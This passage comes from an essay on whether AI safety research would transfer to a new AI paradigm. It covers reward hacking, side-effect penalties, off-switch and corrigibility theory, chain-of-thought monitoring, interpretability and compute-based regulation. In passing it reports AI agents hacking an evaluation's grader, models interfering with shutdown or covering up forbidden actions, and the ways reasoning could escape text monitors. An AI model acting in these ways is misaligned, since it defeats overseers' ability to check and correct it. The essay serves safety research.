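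Before the Riemann proof, Byrnes had described AI's mathematical results as small additions that experts could quickly understand using concepts they already had. He contrasted them with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72 hours or less. The Riemann proof is hard to call small, but people had posed the question and a mathematician had guided the work. The LLMs in the sealed world would instead have to choose their own questions and build one new field on another.

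Byrnes told Liron that, if pressed, he would say he was surprised by how powerful LLMs had become. The 2026 results make his claim about their limits less likely to be true, but he finds it hard to predict from that claim what future LLMs will fail to do.

### Laboratories pursuing alternatives

Several laboratories are investing in "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will change. The best known is Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta in late 2025. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers LLMs a dead end. In an April lecture, he said that human-like intelligence needs a new approach (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026). *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion, about the computing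 cost of two leading LLM training runs.

LeCun's approach, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts abstract features of what will happen next and ignores details such as the exact colour of every pixel. Tech Times reports that preprints from his circle in late May gave the approach some theoretical support but showed that current models are brittle.

Other companies mean different things by "world model". Fei-Fei Li's World Labs wants AI to learn how light falls on surfaces and how objects respond to force (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). Louis Castricato quit his studies of LLMs at Brown to found another company, Overworld. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that "world model" has come to stand for everything today's AI lacks (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*). She also says it is unclear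 whether an internal model of the physical world would produce general intelligence.

Some of the clearest published results come from games. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned a simulation of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and practised inside it. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, it was the first AI to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. Another system, EfficientZero V2, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It did badly in some games that require long exploration before any reward.

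These systems are closer than LLMs to the AI Byrnes fears. He expects brain-like AI to learn a model of the world, plan with it, and get its motives from a reward function. But Minecraft has fixed rules and is far simpler than the real world. Dreamer 4 also uses a transformer, which supports Greenblatt's view that new methods will mix with existing ones.

Researchers working on alternatives to LLMs often describe their systems as more controllable or robust. Byrnes thinks they are generally sincere but mistaken, and outsiders may struggle to check their claims. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises a September TechCrunch report of the same name, with AMI Labs as the main example. Even full openness might not help much if Byrnes is right about the timing. Two years before superintelligence, the method behind it could look about as limited as these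 systems do now, which would make it hard to distinguish from a method that never leads anywhere.

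## What happened to safety research when AI last changed method

After a workshop on AI safety in 2018, the computer scientist Jon Gauthier questioned the assumption that safety solutions for the AI of the day would also help with far more powerful systems. Much of the research discussed there relied on this assumption, including work on specifying rewards and preventing unwanted side effects. Gauthier argued that it holds only if the technology stays broadly the same, and he used the term "paradigmatic gap" for the danger that it won't. If he is right, the value of present safety work depends on how long the present paradigm lasts.

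His example was New York in the 1890s, which had more than 100,000 horses whose waste threatened public health. Engineers had good reason to work on removing the waste until cars made the problem irrelevant. Collisions remained a problem, but airbags and stop lights are very different from methods for controlling runaway horses. A change of technology can therefore remove a problem, or leave it in place but make the old solutions useless.

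Gauthier expected most of the foundations of machine learning, including reinforcement learning and gradient-based learning, to be obsolete within decades. He thought the problem of specifying rewards might disappear with them. Some colleagues replied that safety research could survive a change of paradigm. He accepted this for the most philosophical work but was not convinced about the rest.

Before AI last changed method, the leading systems were agents that learned to play Go and video games by reinforcement learning. By the end of 2022, they were LLMs. Safety research from before this change is the best available evidence on transfer, the degree to which research on one kind of AI system remains useful for another.

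### Rewards and human feedback

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: it earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check each decision about what to throw away.
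- Safe exploration: it experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly discussed agents trained by reinforcement learning and systems trained on labelled examples, but predicted similar problems in other kinds of AI. It also predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

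For a few years LLMs seemed to avoid reward hacking. In pretraining, a model only predicts existing text, so it has no score it can inflate. That changed as developers relied more on reinforcement learning. A model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may do better by tampering with the tests. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to learn how an evaluation was grading them, much as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had warned.

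The problem returned, and no solution was ready. Amodei and colleagues had suggested ten remedies, but only as preliminary ideas. One was to plant loopholes as trip wires and stop any agent that used them, though they warned that a capable agent might recognize the trap.

One of their suggestions for scalable oversight did much better. They proposed training a model to predict the reward, so that people would have to supply it only occasionally. A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got this working on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices from the total reward r it assigned to each clip:

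P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If clip 1 scores one point higher than clip 2, the network predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer it, and with a three-point lead, a 95% chance. The agent then used reinforcement learning to maximise this predicted reward. People judged less than 1% of its behaviour, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of their feedback.

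OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT, and developers still train LLMs on human preferences. Developers had to change little to apply it to LLMs, because raters could compare two written answers instead of two clips. The method requires behaviour that people can judge, but it depends little on how the AI works inside. The method also helped turn LLMs into products that millions of people wanted to use. Some of Gauthier's colleagues had suggested that safety research might itself help bring about a new paradigm, and this is a partial example.

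The method's weaknesses carried over as well. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes an early agent that exploited its learned reward by keeping a Pong rally going indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training prevented this kind of exploitation, but that works only while people can tell good behaviour from bad.

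### Penalties for side effects

Much of the work on side effects took place in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced eight kinds of test. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal, and taking the shortest route pushes it into a corner where the agent can never retrieve it. The agent sees a reward for reaching the goal, but a hidden score also deducts points for trapping the box. Two leading learning algorithms of the time earned high visible rewards but did badly on the hidden scores. Leike and colleagues had expected this, because neither algorithm could infer what the designers wanted but had left out of the visible reward.

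An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world, but the designer has to decide what to compare the world with. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed that two comparisons can go wrong. An agent penalised for any departure from the starting state took a customer's sushi off a conveyor belt so that nobody could eat it. An agent penalised for departures from a world where it had never acted rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Their solution compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and measures how many situations the agent can no longer reach as a result.

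Turner and colleagues generalised this into attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an action for changing the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The other goals could be random, because damage such as breaking an expensive machine gets in the way of most things anyone might want from a factory. Five random goals were enough in the box test. However, the version that learned without a model of its surroundings still disabled its off switch in another test.

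These methods needed a do-nothing action and a way to calculate what the agent could achieve from each situation. Both are easy to supply on a small grid but much harder to supply for an LLM with access to a company's computers. Turner had once estimated a 65% chance that some version of AUP would prevent side effects in a very wide range of real tasks performed by AI below human level. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (Turner, 2022), he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" and wished he had stopped working on such measures much sooner. A commenter who had worked on the same topic agreed and had also moved on.

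The penalty has since returned in a form that LLM agents can use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. An action incurs a penalty when its scores differ from those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The weight on the penalty, λ, changes with experience:

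new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the user will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If α is 5%, one harmful action (a loss of 1) raises λ by the same amount that 19 harmless ones lower it. In tests on software repair and text adventure games, the rate of bad outcomes stayed close to the target, even when weaker models had to restrain a stronger one that was trying to do harm.

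The guarantee covers only the average rate of harm, so a single disaster is still possible. It also holds only if the default is safe and someone notices each failure. Still, a technique its inventor had written off became useful once other researchers removed the part that depended on small, fully specified worlds.

Side effects are now a practical concern. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), which cites work by Amodei, Krakovna and their colleagues, tests LLM agents in situations where reading a piece of information can permanently prevent them from changing it. Most recent evaluations penalise only actions that alter something, so they would miss this kind of mistake.

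### The off switch and MIRI's mathematics

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took a more abstract approach. They didn't know how anyone would build powerful AI, so they studied idealised agents that choose whatever best serves a fixed goal. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues, most of them at MIRI, asked how to make such an agent "corrigible", meaning that it tolerates or helps attempts to correct it or turn it off. If being switched off scores badly, the agent has a reason to disable the switch, and if it scores well, to press the switch itself. The best they could achieve was an agent indifferent to whether the switch was pressed.

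In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a better approach than making a robot indifferent to being switched off. In their game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide. Its goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. They proved that if the person decides rationally, letting the person decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot's beliefs allow for its action being either good or bad.

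For example, suppose the robot gives an action a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 6, because the person allows the action only when it is good. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should ignore the person once e is above 40%. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, it should ignore anyone who chose wrongly more than 1% of the time. The arrangement's safety therefore depends on the robot not becoming too confident.

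Theorists still use the off-switch game, but they have weakened or replaced its main idea. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that even an aligned agent may resist shutdown if it knows something the person doesn't. The paper's own model leaves out uncertainty about what people want and focuses on when a person should step in. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) combines Garber's version with a penalty based on AUP to prove that an agent will keep its off switch working. These results are still some way from practical use because standard LLM training doesn't give a model the explicit uncertainty that the 2016 theorem requires.

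Another result from 2016 depended on the algorithm. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that an agent using Q-learning, a common method for game-playing agents, need not learn to avoid interruptions. Policy-gradient methods, which LLM developers mostly use, lack this property unless modified.

The shutdown problem has outlasted these solutions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an experiment in which some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. It also cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which more training on human feedback made models express a stronger preference to avoid shutdown. Neither result shows that a model values its own survival, since a model might interfere because it was trained to finish tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any record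 of an agent's work into a shutdown test.

Philosophers have also revised the 2015 definition. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down and applies the requirement only in specified circumstances. It allows an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

MIRI's other mathematics has had less visible influence on LLMs. Its best-known result, logical induction (2016), is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved. It doesn't depend on neural networks, so LLMs didn't refute it, but developers don't use it to train or test LLMs. In 2024 MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That decision was partly about the time available, so it is weak evidence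 about whether the mathematics would transfer to LLMs.

### What lasted, and how much that proves

| Line of work | What the method needed | Problem in use in 2025–26? | Method in use in 2025–26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A reward the agent can exploit | Yes, after a quieter period | The 2016 remedies were only sketches |
| Human preferences | Behaviour that people can compare | Yes | Yes, in standard LLM training |
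| Gridworlds | A tiny world and a hidden safety score | Yes, for shutdown and side effects | Newer tests use software and text tasks |
| Side-effect penalties | A do-nothing action and calculable values | Yes | Yes, after major changes |
| Off-switch game | A robot unsure what a fairly rational person wants | Yes | In theory papers |
| MIRI's mathematics | An idealised agent with a fixed goal | Yes, for shutdown | Rarely |

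In these cases, problem statements lasted better than techniques. Gauthier was right that philosophical work would survive, but the more practical problem of specifying rewards survived too. The techniques that reached LLMs needed little knowledge of how the AI worked inside. Preference learning had this property from the start, and the side-effect penalty gained it in 2026.

Problem statements could also stay relevant more easily than techniques, because "avoid side effects" applies to almost any system that acts, whereas a technique has to work on a particular one. A citation in a 2026 paper doesn't show that the old work helped, because researchers would probably have identified those problems without a paper from 2016 once LLM agents began deleting files and resisting shutdown. The early work may have mattered more through the people it trained, such as Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

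The cases are also ones people still remember, which probably makes transfer look more common than it was. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there were 100 lines of safety research in 2017 and 20 of them lasted. If people today remember 80% of those that lasted and 10% of the rest, they remember 16 successes and 8 failures. They would conclude that two-thirds of the work had lasted, when only one-fifth had.

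This was also only one transition, and a milder one than Gauthier had in mind. LLMs are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, and developers still do most of the training before release. Reinforcement learning also became central again within a few years, and reward hacking might not have returned without it. A larger change could make even preference learning less effective. For example, if an AI kept learning after its release, its behaviour could drift away from any of the examples people had compared to train it.

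## Which current safety research depends on language models

The safety techniques that carried over when AI last changed method required little knowledge of a system's internal workings. Today's research agendas differ widely in what they assume. One could fail after a single change to LLM design, while others would apply to almost anything that pursues a goal.

The table compares the agendas by the weakest assumption under which each one's main method still works. The most demanding assumptions come first.

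| Weakest assumption | Agendas that need it | A system that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI writes out its reasoning in readable text | Reading models' written reasoning | An LLM that reasons in internal states |
| Developers pretrain the AI on human data | Character training, most honesty training, tools that translate a model's internal activity into words | An AI that learns only from its own experience |
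| The AI is a neural network | Most other interpretability | A system that does much of its thinking with explicit symbolic rules |
| The AI learns | Deliberately misaligned test models, singular learning theory | A program whose behaviour people write by hand |
| The AI is an agent | Behavioural evaluations, agent foundations | A large group of systems with no single goal |

The order is rough near the bottom, since a program that sorts photographs learns but is hardly an agent. Behavioural evaluations are in the last row because testers only have to give the AI a task and record what it does, though most current tests also require an AI that can read instructions and use a computer. AI control, which tries to prevent damage even from a misaligned AI, is about as general, since much of it requires only that the AI be a computer program.

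### Reading a model's written reasoning

Researchers and automated monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs that it plans to cheat or deceive. This works partly because a transformer computes each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers. Higher layers can use the results of lower ones, but a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a token the model writes. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the network has layers, some of the work has to pass through text.

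As a simplification, suppose each layer of a 60-layer network performs one step of reasoning. A problem that requires 300 consecutive steps then takes at least five passes, so the model must write at least four intermediate tokens. A 50-step problem fits into one pass, so a monitor would see only the answer.

Text also carries little information compared with a model's internal state. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. An internal state of 10,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, could hold 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as much. A developer could therefore feed that state back into the first layer instead of converting it to a token. The model might reason better, but there would be no text to read.

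Research on monitoring a model's written reasoning could lose much of its value even if scaling continues, because future LLMs could solve problems without writing their reasoning out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

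Even readable text can mislead, because a model may settle on an answer before writing a justification for it. Researchers can test for this by restarting the model from the middle of its reasoning many times and checking how often the answer changes. A version of that test might also work on internal states, though it would show only which states affect the answer, not what they mean.

### Character and honesty training

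Anthropic's *Alignment* page says its researchers are trying to work out and implement the ideal persona for Claude. An LLM is a convenient starting point because pretraining has already exposed it to the writing of many kinds of people. Character training can strengthen the behaviour of one kind, such as a patient and principled adviser. With an AI that had never learned from human data, developers would have to build the character from nothing.

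Honesty training might depend less on language models. One method trains a model to add a confession after its answer, admitting any shortcuts it took. In principle, developers could reward accurate confessions from any AI that can report on its own actions, as long as they can check some of the reports. It is harder to ensure honesty in the reports they can't check. An LLM already has a concept of honesty from human text, which may help it extend the lesson to those reports. An AI without that concept could learn to confess only what a checker is likely to find. The table therefore places most honesty training in the second row.

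### Sparse decomposition

Interpretability researchers study the activations inside a network, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A single activation vector may contain thousands of numbers, and none of them has an obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to rewrite this vector as a combination of a few meaningful parts, called features:

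f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the original vector and f is a much longer list of feature strengths. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second line rebuilds the vector from the features. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to reduce the loss, whose first part penalises poor reconstruction and whose second part penalises using many features. After training, perhaps 50 out of 100,000 features are active on a typical input. Researchers then look at which inputs activate a feature and guess what it represents.

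The usual reason for needing a second network is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, three concepts could be stored in two dimensions as arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. If one concept is active, the activation points along its arrow. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if none were active. We can therefore work out what the network represents only if few concepts are active at once.

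The method also has technical faults unrelated to language. For a single feature with true strength s and an arrow of length 1, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when the estimated strength f is s − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 appears as 0.8, and one of strength 0.2 disappears. Researchers call this shrinkage. One remedy, JumpReLU, leaves values above a threshold at full strength and sets the rest to zero. If sparse decomposition works on some future AI, remedies like this should work there too.

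There is good reason to expect sparsity in AIs other than LLMs. Any AI with broad knowledge has far more than it needs for the task in front of it, so most of that knowledge can stay inactive while it mends a pump or reads a contract. If the natural representation hypothesis is right, different AIs trained on the same world also learn similar internal representations, and researchers could match an unfamiliar component to one they already understand in an LLM. Researchers have translated between the representations of different models without matched pairs of examples, but those models all processed text, so this is weak evidence about an AI that learned by acting.

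The evidence for sparsity within LLMs is strong. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each pass raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

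In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons looked confusing. His main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image network in which early researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer. He retrained it with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. If he is right, researchers could often study neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder.

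The experiment used an image network, so its result suggests that readable neurons are not limited to text models, which is encouraging for transfer. But changes in design alone took one layer from almost unreadable to almost fully readable, so the designers of a new kind of AI could also make it much harder to interpret without intending to.

Sparsity might not hold in a system that uses most of its parts all the time, such as one that continuously balances a robot. If an AI kept learning after release, features fitted in January might no longer match the network in March, so researchers would have to keep refitting the decomposition and checking their labels.

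Some other methods already work on more than one architecture. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same technique for finding structured representations to a recurrent network that reverses lists and to LLMs. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it is a better stand-in for some future systems than another transformer would be.

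### Tools that turn activations into words

A newer group of interpretability tools depends more directly on language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the LLM being studied. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

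Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A monitor reading only the model's written reasoning would have missed them.

Training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which ordinary words have unusual meanings. Starting as copies of an LLM probably helps prevent this, because both already use words in the normal way. An AI that never learned language could not write descriptions, so researchers would need a separate LLM as a translator. If the natural representation hypothesis were false, that translator might have no words for the other system's concepts.

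The Jacobian lens also relies on language models having readable outputs. It estimates how an activation in the middle of a network affects the output, then displays the activation as a set of tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that discards noisy data and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The mathematics would apply to any network whose output varies smoothly with its activations, but a robot controller outputs motor commands, and a list of those would be much harder to read than a list of words.

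### Singular learning theory and agent foundations

Singular learning theory studies why training settles on one solution rather than another. A network can often produce nearly the same behaviour with many different parameter settings, and some solutions allow a wider range of settings than others. A learning coefficient measures this range. The smaller the coefficient, the more slowly the set of acceptable settings shrinks as we demand lower error.

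Suppose a model has one setting, w, and its extra error is w². If we make the limit on extra error 10,000 times smaller, the acceptable range of w shrinks 100-fold, so c is 1/2. If the extra error is w⁴, the same change shrinks the range only tenfold, so c is 1/4.

With n training examples, the theory scores each solution by

nL + c log n

where L is the solution's average error and a lower score is better. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.01 and c = 10, while a complex one has L = 0 and c = 50. The simple one wins until n reaches about 43,000, and then the complex one takes over. Safety researchers hope to use results like this to predict when more training will suddenly change how a model behaves.

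The theory requires only weak assumptions, and its equations contain nothing specific to text or transformers, so it could still apply if other systems replace LLMs. But it describes an ideal form of statistical learning that real training only approximates, and estimating c for a large network is hard. Much of the experimental work so far has used small language models, and the theory's practical value for any large system has not yet been shown.

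Agent foundations is even more general because it applies to any goal-directed system. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer asks whether "agent" is a good abstraction, and whether researchers move too easily between theories of superintelligence and today's LLMs. His second question applies to most of the research in the table, since a theory too abstract to yield specific claims about LLMs may also fail to yield them about later systems.

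### Rerunning experiments on a new kind of AI

Defenders of LLM research argue that it would reduce risk even if the first AI capable of taking over is not an LLM. Part of their case is that the research could be applied directly to the new system ("direct transfer"). They assume that this system is at least as capable as today's LLMs but not vastly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do specific things.

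Under those assumptions, researchers could run many existing evaluations on the new AI almost immediately. They could also rebuild "model organisms", which are AIs deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. In one such experiment, some researchers give a model a hidden objective and others try to discover it. In another, researchers put a model in an environment with loopholes, let it learn to exploit them, and check whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere. Much of the work in these studies is finding a worthwhile question and a fair way to answer it. Once that is done, LLM coding assistants could do much of what is needed to repeat the study.

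This argument is convincing about methods, and it fits the record from before LLMs, when problem statements outlasted techniques. It is much less convincing about findings, because the new AI might generalise differently from the same training. Researchers could then run an experiment perfectly and still learn little.

Suppose a questionnaire flags 90% of the LLMs that flatter their users and 10% of those that don't, and that one LLM in five is a flatterer. If an LLM passes, the chance that it is a flatterer falls from 20% to 2.7%. Now suppose that the questionnaire flags half of all AIs of the new kind, whatever their habits. One that passes still has a 20% chance of being a flatterer, but anyone who relied on the earlier results would think it was 2.7%. (All these numbers are invented.)

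The experiment with loopholes shows how this could happen. An LLM that learns to cheat on programming tasks may begin to behave badly in other ways. One possible reason is that in human writing, people who cheat at one thing are often dishonest about others, so training on cheating strengthens a generally dishonest character. An AI that learned without human text would not have picked up this association. The same experiment on that AI might find that bad behaviour doesn't spread, even if the AI would ruthlessly pursue its goals once it had more power.

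Researchers could check a test by training some of the new AIs to misbehave and seeing whether the test caught them. But this check relies on artificial misbehaviour resembling natural misbehaviour. It may not, which is already a concern with LLMs, and researchers would have even less experience of natural misbehaviour in a new system. A new AI might also be better at recognising tests and behaving well during them.

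Nobody can predict how large these differences would be. If the natural representation hypothesis is right, AIs that learn about the same world may generalise in similar ways. But two AIs could both understand the world accurately and still have different goals, and Byrnes expects goals to change most. A sensible rule would be to reuse the tests immediately but treat old results as guesses until researchers had repeated the main experiments.

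That takes time and access. Byrnes thinks the change could happen within two years, perhaps inside one company, in which case outside researchers might get neither. Direct transfer is much more useful if weak versions of the new AI are available for several years, as Greenblatt expects.

LLMs may also be replaced only partly or gradually. They could serve as parts of a larger system, or developers could add new types of layer to a transformer and remove the old ones over time. Researchers could then watch which of their results stopped holding. Google DeepMind's broad definition of the current paradigm would cover much of this change.

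### Using LLMs to build and check their successors

Safety research on LLMs can transfer indirectly even to a new AI that doesn't resemble an LLM. If LLMs do much of the designing, training and monitoring of the new AI, making them trustworthy improves the result. A misaligned LLM could sabotage safety work or steer the new AI towards the LLM's own goals.

Developers would need LLMs that do safety research well, as well as being harmless. Answers to many safety research questions can't be checked quickly, so an LLM could do poor work and report success. Training LLMs to try hard on such questions and to report when they fail is therefore useful however the new AI works internally.

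*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an AI on a large collection of experiments on one "subject model", reward it for solving oversight tasks with verifiable answers, and then teach it to answer questions in ordinary language. A developer could ask this AI, for example, whether the subject model has an objective it would not admit to. The outline does not require the subject model to be an LLM, but a new kind of subject would need a new collection of experiments, and some questions, such as whether the model's written reasoning is genuine, would no longer make sense.

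The value of indirect transfer depends on how useful LLMs are when the new AI appears. If Byrnes is right that they will be ordinary research tools, there would be little for alignment to improve. Even if he is wrong, deciding whether an unfamiliar AI is safe takes the kind of judgement that METR found lacking in LLMs, which may be good at rerunning many experiments long before they can decide which results to believe.

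It also depends on how well aligned today's LLMs are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most of them to be "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future systems. If that is correct, people may be able to rely on LLMs for help for a while before the harder problem arrives. However, evhub made that judgement before this year's hacking incidents.

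Better-aligned LLMs would also help the people who are trying to build the new AI quickly. Alignment makes a model more useful for most purposes, so it could speed up development of the dangerous system while improving the tools for checking it. This is an old objection to alignment research, and it is no stronger here than in general. The problem would be serious if LLMs turned out to be much better at finding new learning methods than at judging whether those methods are safe.

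Even if both kinds of transfer work, the argument leaves out what else the same researchers could do. Some would do more good by working on agent foundations or on protecting society from AI in general, so the fact that LLM research would keep some value does not show that it needs more people.

### How the field divides its effort

There is little public evidence on how the field divides its people and money, and the clearest headcount covers only one agenda. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on breaking models down into their components and explaining the computations. That is a large group for a small field, and most of their methods need a neural network but not specifically a language model.

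They study a narrower range of systems than their methods require. Judging by their titles, only two of the 30 works listed in the entry study agents trained by reinforcement learning, one of which plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Most of the others are about language models or transformers. This suggests that counting publications about LLMs, as Byrnes did on a research forum, overstates how much safety research depends on them, because a researcher may study an LLM for its availability and importance while using a method that would work on other networks. However, researchers have done little testing of these methods on other networks, so their generality is partly a guess.

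Companies' publications are a cruder guide. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 232 posts in seven categories, including 50 on alignment, 39 by the team that stress-tests models and 35 (about 15%) on interpretability. A short note counts as much as a year-long project, and the alignment posts include work from several rows of the table. No category is devoted to agent foundations or learning theory.

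A breakdown of computing power by safety agenda would be more informative, since large experiments are expensive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies make three things public, including how they allocate computing power. The same measure could cover safety research, although it would undercount theory, which takes researchers' time but very little computing power.

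### Anthropic's 18-month horizon

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of priorities. According to Lindsey, the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives several reasons. Written reasoning may reveal less as models improve, so companies need ways to monitor activations directly. Models have also hacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Researchers have found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but they have had more success translating its activations into text. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, though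 Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Choosing a short horizon is a way of conditioning on scaling, and a fairly safe one. By the Lindy formula, the transformer, at nine years old, has a 9/10.5 chance, or about 86%, of still leading after 18 months. Work that becomes useful within that time will usually do so before a new paradigm can make it obsolete. Full reverse engineering requires only a neural network, but the tools that translate activations into words, as researchers now build them, start from an LLM. The change of priorities therefore makes the team's output more useful soon but probably less likely to transfer to a new paradigm. The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalise, so not all transferability is lost.

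Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and now measured progress on practical test tasks. It urged other researchers to do the same and said the field's skills and tools had proved useful on a wider range of problems. If the skills transfer better than the particular results, short-term projects may still prepare researchers for a new kind of AI.

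A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that choosing work by its expected payoff steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The objection has some merit here, because a basic theory of how networks represent knowledge would probably outlast any tool for monitoring Claude. But one could make the same argument for many long-term projects that never produced a theory, and companies have to monitor the models they run now.

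Other groups are still pursuing the older aim of understanding whole networks. Tigges and Cammarata work at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and Cammarata thinks the prospects for this aim are far better than he had feared. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

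## Rules and safety policies tied to training compute

Several laws also rely on the assumption of continued scaling, because they use training compute to determine which AI models need special oversight. This works as long as the most dangerous models are also those trained with the most compute.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. Developers can calculate training compute in advance from the planned model size and amount of data, so a regulator can ask for a risk assessment before training starts. Compute is also a reasonable guide to ability, at least among models built at about the same time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a high compute threshold spares most of the industry, since only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and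 only once or twice a year.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as "pragmatic compromises" between what policymakers want to regulate and what they can measure. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

### Europe's threshold

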